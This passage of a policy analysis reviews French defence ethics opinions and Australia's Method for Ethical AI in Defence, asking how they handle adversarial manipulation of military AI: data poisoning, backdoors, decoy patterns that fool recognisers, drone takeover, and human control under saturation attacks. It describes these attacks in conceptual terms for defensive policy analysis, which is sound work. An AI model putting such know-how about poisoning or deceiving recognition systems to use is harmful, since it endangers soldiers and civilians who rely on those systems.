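According to ActuIA, the ministry said it would study the opinion before Parly commented. In a speech at Creil air base on 10 May 2021, she said that the conclusions supported the position France had held for years, and that France would always say no to "killer robots". She named three principles for military AI: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of the command. She called the committee a compass that allowed researchers to explore AI without crossing France's red lines.

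In the speech, Parly did not go through the recommendations, define "sufficient" control or discuss the safeguards against takeover. She did mention a ministry guide to specifying and qualifying systems that contain AI, the second version of which had recently gone to industry. The guide was meant to make AI interpretable, reliable and robust from specification to operational use. Detailed requirements for testing against attack would belong in such a guide, but Parly did not say whether it contained any.

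### Objections to the distinction

France may have given up little by renouncing SALA. A 2020 report from the Assemblée nationale concluded that a fully autonomous lethal weapon was of no operational interest to the forces. In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a committee member writing in a personal capacity, considered the objection that by defining SALA so narrowly, France was rejecting something nobody wanted and legitimising the weapons it did want.

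He called this a legitimate concern but denied that it was the committee's intention. In his view, the new category focuses the debate on realistic weapons, which remain unacceptable unless they meet the committee's conditions. The opinion supports him, because P5 requires safeguards as well as good intentions. Whether those conditions restrain anyone depends on who enforces them. Jeangène Vilmer suggests that several existing weapons could count as SALIA, including the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, both of which can loiter over an area before attacking. He does not assess how well either resists takeover, although the definition requires such resistance.

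Other bodies define autonomous weapons differently. The International Committee of the Red Cross's definition, quoted by PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, covers any weapon that can select and attack targets autonomously. The drone in the valley would be an autonomous weapon under that definition and a SALIA under the French one. The French committee acknowledges in an annex that such differences affect how people classify weapons already in service. French summaries of the policy also vary. *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif*, from the Paris business school EGE, describes SALA as weapons that select and attack targets without "sufficient" human intervention, which could include some of the French committee's SALIA.

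The committee calls the difference between SALA and SALIA a difference in kind, while de Rochegonde places automation and autonomy on a continuum. The committee can reasonably answer that a weapon's programming either allows it to exceed its framework or does not. But resistance to takeover comes in degrees. Anyone with a cheap transmitter may be able to take over one drone, while only a state that has captured a copy and studied it for months could take over another. A boundary that depends partly on that resistance needs a threshold, and the committee does not provide one.

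*Frankreich* (2021), a short comment on Jeangène Vilmer's article by the German anti-militarist group IMI, objected that speed and the volume of material would prevent a person from making a properly informed final decision. This objection only partly applies, because the committee does not require a final human decision before every shot. But the committee also warns that a faster pace gradually pushes people out. Its remedies are training, limits set beforehand, and enough information for operators to follow the mission and step in. An enemy who corrupts that information would weaken the last remedy.

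FMES (2025), a French strategic studies institute, argued that the debate concentrates too much on SALA and should consider the roles of people and technology throughout the decision chain. The committee had left decision aids for later work because it thought mixing the subjects would not help. This separation is hard to maintain for manipulation, because a false target produced by a headquarters' software can reach a SALIA as a proper order within a valid framework. The weapon could then attack the wrong place even if all its safeguards worked as intended.

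## France: later opinions on digital equipment and AI

The French defence ethics committee set aside decision aids in its 2021 opinion, but took them up in a 2022 opinion on soldiers' digital equipment and a broader 2025 opinion on AI. The 2025 opinion recommended that commanders be able to raise or lower the level of automation, and that soldiers learn to notice when an AI function has gone wrong and take over from it. All three opinions are only advice to the minister.

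### Corrupted information in the 2022 opinion

The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'environnement numérique des combattants* (2022) covers the forces' digital tools, soldiers' own phones and watches, and the networks they use. The committee repeated its 2021 warning that an attacker might take control of a system, and added that an attacker might also change which targets soldiers choose by influencing how they assess the situation. The second kind of attack is harder to notice. For example, a crew whose screen shows enemy tanks in the wrong valley may plan a strike there without realising that anything is wrong. As in 2021, the committee named data poisoning and backdoors among the possible methods.

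Its firmest response is R5, which requires a decision, when a system is put into service, either to accept or to treat the risk that poor security will distort soldiers' judgement and decisions. This resembles the choice that a British risk owner faces, though the committee did not specify what evidence the decision needs. It reasoned that decisions will be sound if the responsible authority has approved the system's level of security. That goes too far, because an adversary can mislead even a perfectly secure system by changing what it observes, for example by placing a decoy in front of a camera.

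The committee was also concerned about dependence on digital tools. Besides the blind trust it had described in 2021, it feared that soldiers might become unwilling to take back control. It considered the ability to decide without their usual digital tools both an ethical and an operational requirement, and recommended regular training in degraded conditions. R13 adds exercises with biased information and with more information than people can process. For example, an instructor could send false vehicle positions to a headquarters to test whether staff notice the errors.

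Such an exercise could also provide evidence for R7, which calls for a defined level of guarantee for the person and the machine together. A French team that followed R7 would have to justify assuming that an officer will catch most false targets, whereas British teams can assume this without justifying it.

In R8, the committee asked commanders to assess how much human error they will accept when a soldier's judgement contradicts the system. Suppose a display shows an empty wood, but a tank commander sees fresh tracks leading into it and halts the column. He may be wrong, and the system's logs will show that he ignored the display. If his superiors have not decided beforehand to tolerate some such mistakes, he has a good reason to follow the display next time, even if an enemy has corrupted it.

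### Date and scope of the opinion on AI

The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* is undated. A Senate report, *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026), dates it to 14 January 2025. A parliamentary amendment, *Amendement n° AE1* (Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026), gives 12 February 2025. The committee probably adopted the opinion on the first date and published it on the second. Its opinion on autonomous weapons also has two dates, 6 January and 29 April 2021.

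The new opinion contains nine principles and 12 recommendations. To prepare it, the committee heard civilian and military witnesses and visited units that develop or use AI. The committee stressed that military AI covers much more than autonomous weapons, so the opinion also applies to software that proposes targets to an artillery officer.

One of its examples is DeMAIA, a system for the army's Griffon armoured vehicles. A Griffon has six cameras, and the crew struggles to use all the pictures. DeMAIA can spot people or equipment up to three kilometres away and draws a red rectangle around them. A camouflage pattern that stopped the rectangle from appearing would exploit the problem DeMAIA is meant to solve, because the crew would probably not be looking closely at that part of the picture.

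### A definition of robustness that includes attack

In paragraph 47, the committee makes robustness one of three criteria for a dependable system. The others are conformity, which means that results match the system's purpose and specification, and transparency. Robustness is the extent to which a system does what it should, reliably and precisely, when it faces:

- unforeseen events, such as an enemy attack or misuse by its operators
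- data that differ from its training data
- a failure, in which case the committee asks whether the system switches to degraded modes and whether it recovers its capabilities

JSP 936 places hostile inputs under security and recovery under resilience. The French definition of robustness covers both, so a supplier using it could not call a recognition system robust after testing it only in mud and snow.

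Under the French definition, a system also counts as more robust if it copes well after an attack has succeeded. Suppose a printed pattern fools the cameras of two armoured vehicles. The first vehicle's software keeps reporting an empty road. The second vehicle's software detects that the camera and the radar disagree, warns the crew and relies on radar until the two agree again. The second system is therefore more robust, even though its camera was also fooled.

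The committee doesn't specify which attacks to try or how often a system may fail. It lists enemy attack as an example of an unforeseen event, but testers can only try attacks that someone has foreseen. Its fifth principle, which opposes prior bans on research topics, could help with this. The committee reasons that French forces need to know what devices an enemy might use, even if ethics would forbid France to use them. That reasoning would support a laboratory that develops new ways to fool French systems.

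Principle 7 requires each system to have defined uses and to be tested and validated for them. The committee wants the forces to consider repeating these checks as systems and uses evolve, at a frequency that suits the stakes. A new enemy technique changes neither the system nor its use, so a project could follow the principle without testing for that technique.

In Recommendation 2, the committee calls for evaluation in proportion to the benefits the forces want and the risks they want to avoid. This makes sense for an application that identifies spare parts from a photograph, which needs less testing than a recogniser that selects targets. It is less helpful when both the benefits and the risks are large. An automatic defence against drones could save a base or shoot down a friendly helicopter, and the committee does not explain whether the large benefit calls for stricter tests or justifies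 tolerating more failures.

### Data pollution and its countermeasures

Paragraph 49 describes three data security risks. "Pollution" of the data can distort what a model learns, missing reference data can stop a system from working, and sensitive information can be stolen. Pollution may be intentional or not, so the term covers an annotator's mistakes as well as deliberate poisoning by an enemy.

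Errors can be deadly even without enemy involvement. Le Gleut and colleagues cite the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which several sources attributed to targeting errors by the American system Maven. The senators take no position on who was responsible, but use the case to illustrate the danger of wrong or outdated data.

Accidental and deliberate pollution still need different checks. Suppose that a training set contains a million images and an inspector examines 500 at random. If annotators have mislabelled 2 per cent of the set, the inspector should find about ten errors. If an enemy has planted 50 doctored images, the chance that the inspector sees even one is:

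$$1-\left(1-\frac{50}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{500} \approx 0.025$$

The inspection would give a good estimate of the annotators' carelessness and would almost certainly miss the attack.

In paragraph 50, the committee notes that technical recommendations already exist, including choosing suitable technology for each use and countermeasures such as watermarks, cryptography and special training for models. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help show where data or a model came from. Cryptographic signatures can reveal whether someone has altered a file since a trusted person signed it. A signature would not reveal that the photographer had unknowingly photographed a decoy before signing the file. Special training probably includes manipulated examples.

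The list of risks leaves out physical deception, such as covering a lorry with a printed sheet, which changes the scene rather than the data. The opinion covers this kind of attack only through its definition of robustness.

Recommendation 4 is much weaker than the preceding analysis. The committee asks only that the training accompanying new AI systems raise awareness of information-security risks. It does not recommend that projects adopt the countermeasures it has just listed, or that anyone test them. The Theatrum Belli commentary *Repenser la cybersécurité à l'ère de l'IA de défense* contrasts established doctrine for protecting military information systems with the newer problem of attacks on the AI itself. A general information-security course could easily cover the first and omit the second.

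A soldier who knows about poisoning may report a strange result instead of ignoring it, but awareness would not let a vehicle crew find a backdoor in a model. R5 in the 2022 opinion was stronger because it made security risks part of the decision to put a system into service. The committee presents its later opinion as a continuation of the earlier ones, so R5 still stands as advice, but a project manager who reads only the AI opinion won't find it.

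Recommendation 3 does more to protect against data poisoning. It calls for training and test data that the forces control and that suit both their military use and the degree of national control they want. The committee admits that this is expensive but says France must accept the cost. The committee also wants to preserve the ability to work with allies as far as possible, which may mean accepting data that French staff have not checked.

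### Human decisions in a hostile environment

According to Le Gleut and colleagues, France's official position is that weapons need "appropriate" human control, a term it considers more practical than "meaningful" control. The committee similarly says that how much human control a system needs depends on the operator's fatigue, stress and skill, the system's transparency, and how complex and fast-changing the surroundings are. It wants experiments and detailed evaluations to inform this judgement, as well as ergonomic studies that include degraded conditions. This is the opinion's clearest demand for evidence about human control, though the committee does not ask for trials in which someone tries to deceive the operator.

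Under Principle 8, human decisions about using AI depend on the context, including whether the environment is hostile, and must remain subject to the commander's assessment of the situation. The principle leaves open whether a hostile environment calls for more or less human involvement, and the committee gives reasons for both.

The argument for less human involvement is speed. In paragraph 58, the committee says that the forces will have to automate some tasks when they face saturating attacks, an enemy's automated systems or other high-intensity combat. A saturating attack uses more missiles or drones than the defenders can deal with at once. For example, if 40 drones will reach a base in two minutes and an operator needs ten seconds to check and engage each one, the operator can deal with 12 and the other 28 will get through.

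Under Recommendation 6, technology should therefore let commanders and their delegates vary the automation of certain functions where appropriate. On a quiet day, the operator at the base could approve every shot. When the swarm appears, the commander could let the system fire by itself at small objects flying towards the base, but still require approval for anything as large as a helicopter.

Saintoul and colleagues, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, consider this recommendation ambiguous. They argue that it seems to compromise France's refusal ever to accept fully autonomous weapons, because the committee's opinion does not expressly rule them out. They credit Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri with the observation that the position has shifted.

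The critics are right that recommendation 6 sets no upper limit on automation. But the committee insists that human responsibility applies in all circumstances, and it has not withdrawn its 2021 opinion, which rejects such weapons. A commander who increases automation still sets the limits within which the system works. The criticism would be stronger if commanders could increase automation so far, or for so long, that those limits no longer restricted the system. The committee could have removed the doubt by adding a sentence that set a maximum.

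### Noticing a fault and taking back control

The case for more human involvement is in the recommendations on training. Under recommendation 7, soldiers should learn to detect when an AI function is "degraded, polluted or insufficient" and when they need to take back control. They should also learn to understand the documents that explain how a system works and what data its makers used to train and test it. Those documents could warn crews about known attacks, although the committee does not list such warnings among their contents. Under recommendation 8, soldiers should keep practising the basic skills of their trade so that they can fight in degraded mode or without AI.

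The two recommendations depend on each other. Suppose that an enemy has corrupted a recogniser. Let *p* be the probability that the crew notices, *d* the share of enemy vehicles that it finds by eye after switching the recogniser off, and *u* the share that it finds if it keeps trusting the recogniser. The share of vehicles that it finds on average is:

$$S = p\,d + (1-p)\,u$$

If *d* is 0.6 and *u* is 0.1, a crew that notices the fault one time in five finds 20 per cent of the vehicles, and a crew that notices it four times in five finds 50 per cent. But if years of relying on the recogniser have reduced *d* to 0.2, the second crew finds only 18 per cent. Recommendation 7 is meant to raise *p* and recommendation 8 to protect *d*, while raising *u* is a job for engineers.

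The committee says operators and commanders must be free to reach a different decision from the one a system proposes, drawing on experience, intuition or discussion with their staff. It calls doubt about the system legitimate and says that commanders who are unsure should make the checks they need "when possible". This protects the tank commander who halts outside the wood, as long as he has time to send someone to look. The committee does not establish how often soldiers notice a corrupted output, which only experiments can show.

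### Saturation combined with deception

A capable enemy would both flood a defence and deceive it. Cheap drones could force a commander to switch to automatic fire, and a few disguised ones could then exploit the software's weaknesses while nobody was checking its decisions. Or the enemy could first corrupt a few results so that the crew lost confidence and took back control, then send the swarm against a defence that could handle only 12 drones.

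The best setting depends on how badly the attack has damaged the system. In the example of 40 drones, an automatic defence that stops 90 per cent lets four through, while manual control lets 28 through. The operator can stop only 12 of the 40, so automation remains the better choice until manipulation cuts its success rate below 30 per cent. On this measure, a commander should often keep using a system known to be vulnerable.

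The calculation changes if the manipulation can also make the defence fire at the wrong targets. Stopping 24 more drones might not justify shooting down a helicopter full of wounded soldiers. The committee recommends varying automation by function rather than across the whole system, and this is the most promising way to handle the trade-off. The forces can automate functions whose errors waste ammunition and keep human approval for those whose errors kill their own soldiers or civilians.

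The committee leaves the choice of setting to the commander and does not require a change after any test result, however bad. This is sensible, because an enemy who learned a fixed rule could trigger it on purpose. But the commander needs to know how the system performs under attack at each setting, and the committee does not require anyone to find out. It also asks that a decision-support tool be robust enough to propose reliable "reflex solutions" to an overloaded commander, which assumes that the tool will work when the commander is least able to check it.

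Variable automation also means more testing. If a system has four functions and each has three levels of automation, there are:

$$3^4 = 81$$

possible combinations. Principle 7 implies that commanders should use only combinations that testers have validated, so projects will probably have to offer a few fixed modes instead of a free choice. The issue could soon arise in practice. The French army and the defence AI agency plan to have an experimental robotic combat unit, Pendragon, by 2027. According to Le Gleut and colleagues, about 20 ground and air machines will cooperate autonomously in support of a human leader.

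The committee's arrangements for reporting problems are incomplete. Principle 9 requires commanders to report their decisions to a higher authority. Paragraph 70 calls for a record of errors in tests and operations, including their nature and context, but the recommendation that follows is only that the forces make operators aware of the need for feedback. The 2022 opinion was more specific, calling for operational feedback to reach all operational circles as well as technical and legal authorities. Neither opinion requires the recipients to reconsider the level of automation.

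### What binds the French forces

The committee's advice becomes compulsory only if other texts adopt it or already require the same thing.

| Text | Date | Force | Relevance to manipulated systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions | 1977 | Treaty obligation on France | Legal review of new weapons, means and methods of war |
| Ministerial AI strategy | January 2024 | Instruction to the whole ministry | Unknown, as its text does not appear to be public |
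| Instruction on the defence AI agency | September 2024 | Internal rules of the agency | Certification and technical evaluation |
| Opinion on the use of AI | January 2025 | Advice to the minister | Robustness, data pollution, variable automation |

The committee wants legal reviews to cover AI from start to finish, particularly when it identifies or classifies targets or opens fire. It argues that AI is not itself a weapon and so cannot be an illegal one, but that some uses may be unlawful because nobody can limit their effects. In 2022 it said the review applied to digital tools that can cause damage or destruction, directly or as an integral part of a weapon. The newer wording could also cover separate software that proposes targets. However, the conditions for a fresh review have not changed since 2021, and it is still unclear whether a new enemy trick would meet them.

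The AI strategy is a ministerial instruction dated 18 January 2024 that applies to all the armed forces, directorates and services of the ministry. Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, presented it that March. According to the committee, it is meant to speed up the use of AI in defence. Its reference number includes the letters "DR", which normally mark a French document for restricted circulation, so outsiders cannot check whether it requires tests against attack.

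The defence AI agency, AMIAD, began work on 1 May 2024. The Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024) makes its director the ministry's technical authority on defence AI. The agency can certify AI products where appropriate, and one of its teams checks the agency's own products and organises the evaluation of outside products. Its security experts work on protecting AI across the ministry, and a legal and ethics team leads discussion of those questions. The instruction mentions no particular attack and does not give the director an express power to withdraw a vulnerable system from service. The ministry issued a further instruction on the agency in January 2026.

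AMIAD also has a risk team called SANGRIA, which assesses algorithms before the forces build them into defence systems. According to Le Gleut and colleagues, AMIAD examines the whole system around an algorithm, including the means of supervising it, securing it and taking back control. This assessment is the closest France comes to an official procedure for considering technical weaknesses and human control together. If the team found that a pattern fooled DeMAIA, it could also ask whether the crew would notice and what they could do next. Le Gleut and colleagues do not report what happens if the team finds the answers unsatisfactory. AMIAD had 202 staff in March 2026 and expects to have more than 300 by 2027.

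The senators call poisoning a credible threat and say that backdoors are possible when nobody fully controls how a model is developed and supplied. They want systems to be evaluated regularly throughout their lives. But their main recommendations do not mention manipulation, and in one they urge France to develop ever more autonomous systems for defensive purposes without multiplying new rules. They cite the committee's argument about saturating attacks to support greater automation, but in that passage they do not mention its advice that soldiers should learn to recognise polluted functions. They also argue that lethal force against people is no longer directly at issue when machines fight machines. This argument is persuasive when one drone shoots down another over open country, but less so if the enemy can make the defending drone mistake a crewed aircraft for a target.

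In June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, designated defence AI an essential security interest. The Ministère des Armées' press release *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) commits the ministry to controlling and protecting the whole life cycle of its AI, which fits the committee's advice on data. The designation also lets the ministry use exceptional purchasing procedures, which could cut some delays from months to weeks. The press release does not require testing a system against attack before such a purchase.

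No published French text from 2025 or 2026 appears to turn the committee's recommendations on AI into orders. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government lists the committee's opinion among the steps that formed France's position on military AI, but does not adopt any particular recommendation. In July 2026, deputies adopted an amendment by Saintoul and colleagues that adds a reference to the opinion to a proposed resolution on autonomous weapons. The amendment's sponsors note that the opinion is not the government's official position, and the resolution asks the government to publicly clarify that position.

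## Australia: the Method for Ethical AI in Defence

Australia's guidance comes from a workshop rather than a ministry or standing committee. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) summarises the workshop's discussions and turns them into questions and forms for project teams. It records support for testing AI in adversarial scenarios, which JSP 936 Part 1 does not expressly require, but it is not binding.

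### The workshop and the report's status

The idea came from Plan Jericho, a Royal Australian Air Force programme, which organised the workshop with the Defence Science and Technology Group, the defence department's science agency, and a research centre for trusted autonomous systems. The workshop brought together 104 people from 45 organisations in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. Participants included people from the armed forces, universities, arms companies and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

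Small groups each considered one use of AI, such as applying force or managing personnel. They posted "hypotheses", short statements about what the forces should or should not do, on an online platform where others could vote and add evidence. Only 56 people used the platform. They entered 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, and cast 964 votes. The organisers kept a hypothesis if it had more than 11 contributors, over 80 per cent agreement and enough good evidence. They then combined these hypotheses with advice from defence officials and with existing ethics frameworks.

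This filter removes eccentric ideas, but it suits general concerns better than specialist ones. An attack that only three participants understood might never draw 12 contributors, however dangerous it was. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that their data were patchy and that one workshop could not cover every ethical question.

The Method states on its cover that it "does not represent an official position of Defence". It has a 2020 copyright notice and is dated January 2021. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released it on 16 February 2021 to support the potential development of policy. Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts called it useful and wanted to apply its tools to projects such as the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed military aircraft. The department was still reviewing the Method's checklist internally, according to iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI*. Devitt and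 Copeland (2022), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, confirmed that Australia had not adopted an ethics framework for military AI. Even so, CSET's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a study from a Georgetown University think tank, rated the Method the clearest statement on the subject from any of America's Indo-Pacific allies.

### The five facets

Devitt and colleagues sorted 20 topics into five "facets" of ethical AI, each with its own question. About half the topics relate to manipulation.

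| Facet | Question | Topics that bear on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Command |
| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Human factors, scope, confidence, resilience |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Sovereign capability, safety, supply chain, test and evaluation, misuse and risks |
| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | Protected symbols and surrender |
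| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Accountability |

The Method puts most of its advice on attacks under trust, and human control under governance. A project could therefore have an engineer write about trust and an operations officer write about control, without either reading the other's answer.

Two of the trust topics, safety and sovereign capability, concern opponents less than their names suggest. Under safety, participants wanted experiments, simulations and limited live trials in varied conditions. Devitt and colleagues explain "robust" in this topic as safe in contexts that differ from training, which does not clearly include an attack. Under sovereign capability, participants worried that foreign suppliers and American export rules might restrict Australia's use of its own equipment. They discussed tampering under the supply chain topic.

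### Advice on adversaries

The most direct advice on evasion attacks appears under test and evaluation. Devitt and colleagues warn that deep learning, the technique behind most modern image recognition, makes mistakes even in ideal conditions. An opponent can exploit this with images or interference that target the classification software rather than the operator. Participants saw value in testing AI under "significant adversarial scenarios" and suggested repeating tests throughout design and use. For example, a team might put a printed sheet on a lorry and fly a drone over it before the drone enters service. But the paper does not explain what makes a scenario significant, how much the attacker should know, or what failure rate is too high. It also quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence.

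In discussing supply chains, participants noted that AI from insecure suppliers may contain backdoors or be easy to hack. They proposed better records of where data come from, and considered using AI to check the origin of components and flag gaps for further checking. The Method for Ethical AI in Defence compares this to buying art, where a certified history should accompany the work. Participants were less sure that a military supply chain should be transparent. Their caution makes sense, because an opponent could use a published list of the websites that supplied training images to choose where to post doctored ones.

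The topic of misuse and risks covers poisoned data as well as hacking. Participants wanted ways to detect when "dirty data" has made a system behave badly and to correct it. Such methods would help with a model that behaves strangely all the time, but less with one that has a backdoor.

In the worst case, an opponent turns a machine against its owner. Devitt and colleagues cite an American RQ-170 surveillance drone, which they say Iran captured by taking control of it and landing it. They also mention that in 2009 insurgents reportedly used software that cost 26 dollars to intercept a Predator drone's unencrypted video, though they did not control the aircraft. They say that systems must resist attack or be able to defend themselves, and must protect their communications. This requirement is worded more firmly than the passage on adversarial testing, but a project could satisfy it by encrypting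 the radio link, which would not stop a painted lorry from deceiving the system.

They also want developers to consider when to withhold code and documentation, because people who want to corrupt a model need access to it. This advice conflicts with the traceability facet, under which the forces should record each system's data, training and decision models and, where appropriate, make the records public. After a mistaken strike, such records could help investigators work out whether someone had deceived the recogniser, but an opponent who obtained them would have the kind of full knowledge that Woo and Lee gave their attacker.

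Participants discussing resilience, part of the governance facet, wanted systems that can foresee, contain and recover from abnormal situations. They considered using a second AI system to watch for anomalies, particularly where cyberattack is a risk. It would learn to recognise expected faults from examples and look for unusual patterns by itself, and the system would then calculate how and when to reconfigure itself. Devitt and colleagues do not say whether a person must approve the change, although the governance facet's question is how people control AI.

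A Method for Ethical AI in Defence makes its strongest statement about deception in its discussion of law. Participants suggested that AI could recognise protected symbols, such as the red cross, and prevent mistaken attacks on hospitals. One proposal, "MinAI" or minimally just AI, would add this ability to existing weapons, so that a missile diverts when it detects a protected symbol. An enemy could then protect a rocket launcher by painting a red cross on it. The paper calls this perfidy, the abuse of protections that the laws of war give to people and places. It concludes that systems meant to improve compliance with those laws must operate in an information environment that "anticipates deception".

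They don't describe what such an environment would contain. A sensible design would weigh the two possible errors differently, since treating a false red cross as real lets a launcher escape, while ignoring a real one may kill patients. The weapon could hold its fire and refer the case to an officer who has another source of information.

The Method discusses corrupted advice under command, in its responsibility facet. Devitt and colleagues warn that deliberate corruption of a system that processes intelligence could undermine human decisions in risky or destabilising ways, but they leave the problem to future research. Because command overlapped with all the other uses of AI, they had also left it out of those the groups discussed, despite significant evidence that AI would affect it most. More practically, they suggest rules that allocate responsibility beforehand. Without them, an operator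 may become a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. An officer who approved a strike on a lorry that the enemy had disguised as a launcher could easily be blamed in this way.

### Human control and tested performance

In the governance facet, the point at which people exercise control depends on the system and its surroundings. Devitt and colleagues support this with a nine-stage "system of control" for weapons, which Australia presented at international talks in Geneva in 2019. It starts with law and policy, continues through design, testing, certification, the choice of weapon, limits on its use, final training and strategic controls, and ends with an evaluation after the action.

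If testers found at stage three that a painted marking made a recogniser mistake lorries for rocket launchers, the finding could affect certification at stage four, the choice of weapon at stage five, and the limits on its use at stage six. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* lists the stages but does not explain how a finding passes from one to the next, so the commander who sets the limits might never hear of the marking.

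Several governance topics make control depend on performance. Participants thought that AI should enter service only after trials had demonstrated its effectiveness. They also argued that full autonomy requires very high reliability and robustness, which developers had not yet achieved. By that reasoning, if a painted marking can fool a recognition system, that system should not choose targets by itself. But Devitt and colleagues do not specify the level of performance required for any degree of autonomy, and they leave unclear whether robustness includes resistance to attack.

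The Method for Ethical AI in Defence also questions whether a human decision-maker is always a sufficient safeguard, because people make mistakes and a complex machine can confuse them even when they have plenty of time. Like the MoD, it sees little benefit in human approval for very fast defences. Users who have only seen a system work well may never learn its limits, which is a good reason to include examples that fool the system, such as painted lorries, in operators' training.

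*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* calls for "calibrated trust", meaning that people rely on the AI when it is dependable and step in when it is not. It expects experiments and real use to reveal what information people need for this. A trial in which someone tries to deceive the operators would supply some of that information, but the paper does not call for one.

Participants considered whether AI should report its confidence along with its advice. The authors explain why the usual figure is not enough. Many recognisers give each class of object a score *z* and convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

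$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a recogniser has classes only for tanks, lorries and rocket launchers, and gives an object scores of 2, 1 and 0 for them, the formula produces probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same probabilities, although such low scores may mean that the object resembles none of the three. The formula has to divide 100 per cent among the available classes, so an unfamiliar decoy can still receive a high probability of being a tank.

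Devitt and colleagues therefore call for a separate measure of whether the model can recognise this kind of object. An operator who saw a low value could ask for a second look. This would help most against crude decoys, because a capable attacker could adjust a pattern until it scored well on both measures. Neither the new measure nor human approval would reveal a hidden vehicle.

### The checklist and the risk matrix

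The workshop's organisers wrote three optional tools for project teams. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) later applied the Method to a planned command system, and Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) used it in a case study of an industry project.

The checklist has six items. A team starts by describing the military context (A) and the decisions the AI will support (B). The team explains how the AI works with human operators and what countermeasures protect against misuse (C). It then sets out which frameworks it will use (D), brings in experts in subjects such as law and human factors (E), and applies suitable methods of verification and validation (F).

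Item C is the best place to connect an attack with human control because its answer should cover both operators and countermeasures. For the painted lorry, the team could write that an analyst will study the drone's picture before anyone approves a strike. This works only if the team understands "misuse" to include hostile action. Devitt and colleagues discuss hacking and poisoned data under that heading, although the word suggests a careless owner, and a footnote to item C directs teams to the governance and trust topics. The Defence Science and Technology Group's brochure *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* presents the tools to project managers but omits both the footnote and the topics, so a manager who read only the brochure could complete item C without considering an enemy.

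The checklist has no field for a test result or for the name of the person who must deal with it. The ethical AI risk matrix, a table with one row for each project activity, has more room for both. The Method illustrates the matrix with an example about unfair bias. The last column of the table below shows how a team might record the painted marking.

| Field | Example by Devitt and colleagues | Possible entry for the painted lorry |
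|---|---|---|
| Activity | AI project activity | Test the recogniser against painted markings |
| Ethical issue | Unjust bias in the algorithm | Trust: test and evaluation |
| Risk to project objectives | High | High |
| Actions | Evaluate and reduce bias | Retrain the model and repeat the attack |
| Timeline | First two quarters | Third quarter |
| Outcome | Less project risk, such as more support from stakeholders | Fewer lorries reported as launchers |
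| Person responsible | Stakeholder 1 | Head of testing |
| Status | 50 per cent complete | Open |

The matrix usefully assigns the problem to a named person and sets a deadline. But that person is responsible for an activity and, unlike a British risk owner, may have no authority to accept the residual risk or refuse the system. The form also has no field for residual risk, so the row could read "100 per cent complete" after retraining even if the marking still fooled the system one time in five.

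The risk column measures danger to the project's objectives, not to people. A team whose objective was to deliver a working recogniser by June could rate the marking "low" if fixing it would not delay delivery, but would probably rate it "high" if lawful use were also an objective.

The form has no field for human control. The team could write under "actions" that an analyst must check every launcher, but the form does not prompt the team to do so or to find out whether the analyst notices the marking.

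### The Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan

A contractor on a larger programme would also write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP) if the programme's ethical risk was "above a certain threshold". Devitt and colleagues do not define the threshold. A team that had not looked for attacks might rate its risk as low and so never have to write a LEAPP.

A Method for Ethical AI in Defence includes draft instructions for the plan and labels them an unofficial example, not approved for use. The draft refers to an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI" but has "XXXX" in place of the reference number. Its many "shall" clauses would bind a contractor only if the department put them in a contract, and the paper calls for officials and industry to comment on the text before that happens.

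Several parts of the plan would be relevant to the painted lorry. The contractor describes the environments in which the AI will work, the decisions it will make or support, and how the software works with human operators. It also lists the countermeasures "within the AI software" that prevent misuse. This wording excludes some of the best defences, such as a thermal camera or a rule against automatic strikes near roads. Finally, the contractor sets out its verification and validation methods and how it will supervise subcontractors, who might collect the training images.

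The draft comes closer than the other tools to requiring evidence about the people who operate the system. At set points in the design, the contractor must test whether the equipment and software suit the operators' expected performance, skills and training. One of those tests could measure how many painted lorries operators identify when shown a mixture of lorries and real launchers. The legal and ethical assurance staff also help decide which functions to assign to people, hardware or software, so they could use the result to argue for an independent check. However, the draft does not require a test with manipulated inputs, so an ordinary usability trial would meet its requirements.

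A LEAPP is a plan, so the contractor would write much of it before the tests. A bad result would probably go into the separate verification records, and the draft does not require the contractor to revise the plan afterwards or alert the department. The department would use the plan to follow the contractor's progress, assess risk and prepare its own work, including the legal review of a new weapon. If the contractor did add the marking, the lawyers could ask about it before the weapon entered service.

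CSET values the tools because they let the department check, before procurement goes further, that contractors have acted on the ethical risks they identified. This is a strength because a company is less likely to forget a problem and a deadline that it has written down. But the check, like the British duty to report known vulnerabilities, covers only risks that someone has identified.

### Questions in place of principles

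Participants noticed that existing principles for ethical AI differed in kind and justification and could contradict one another. They thought principles needed a clear method and further governance arrangements to be effective. Devitt and colleagues therefore gave developers questions to ask and topics to consider rather than a single set of principles. This approach also suited a group with no authority to make policy.

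Open questions can remain useful as new attacks emerge. The report does not mention prompt injection, but a team building a language model for a headquarters could discuss it under "How can AI be trusted?" A list of attacks written in 2019 would probably have left it out.

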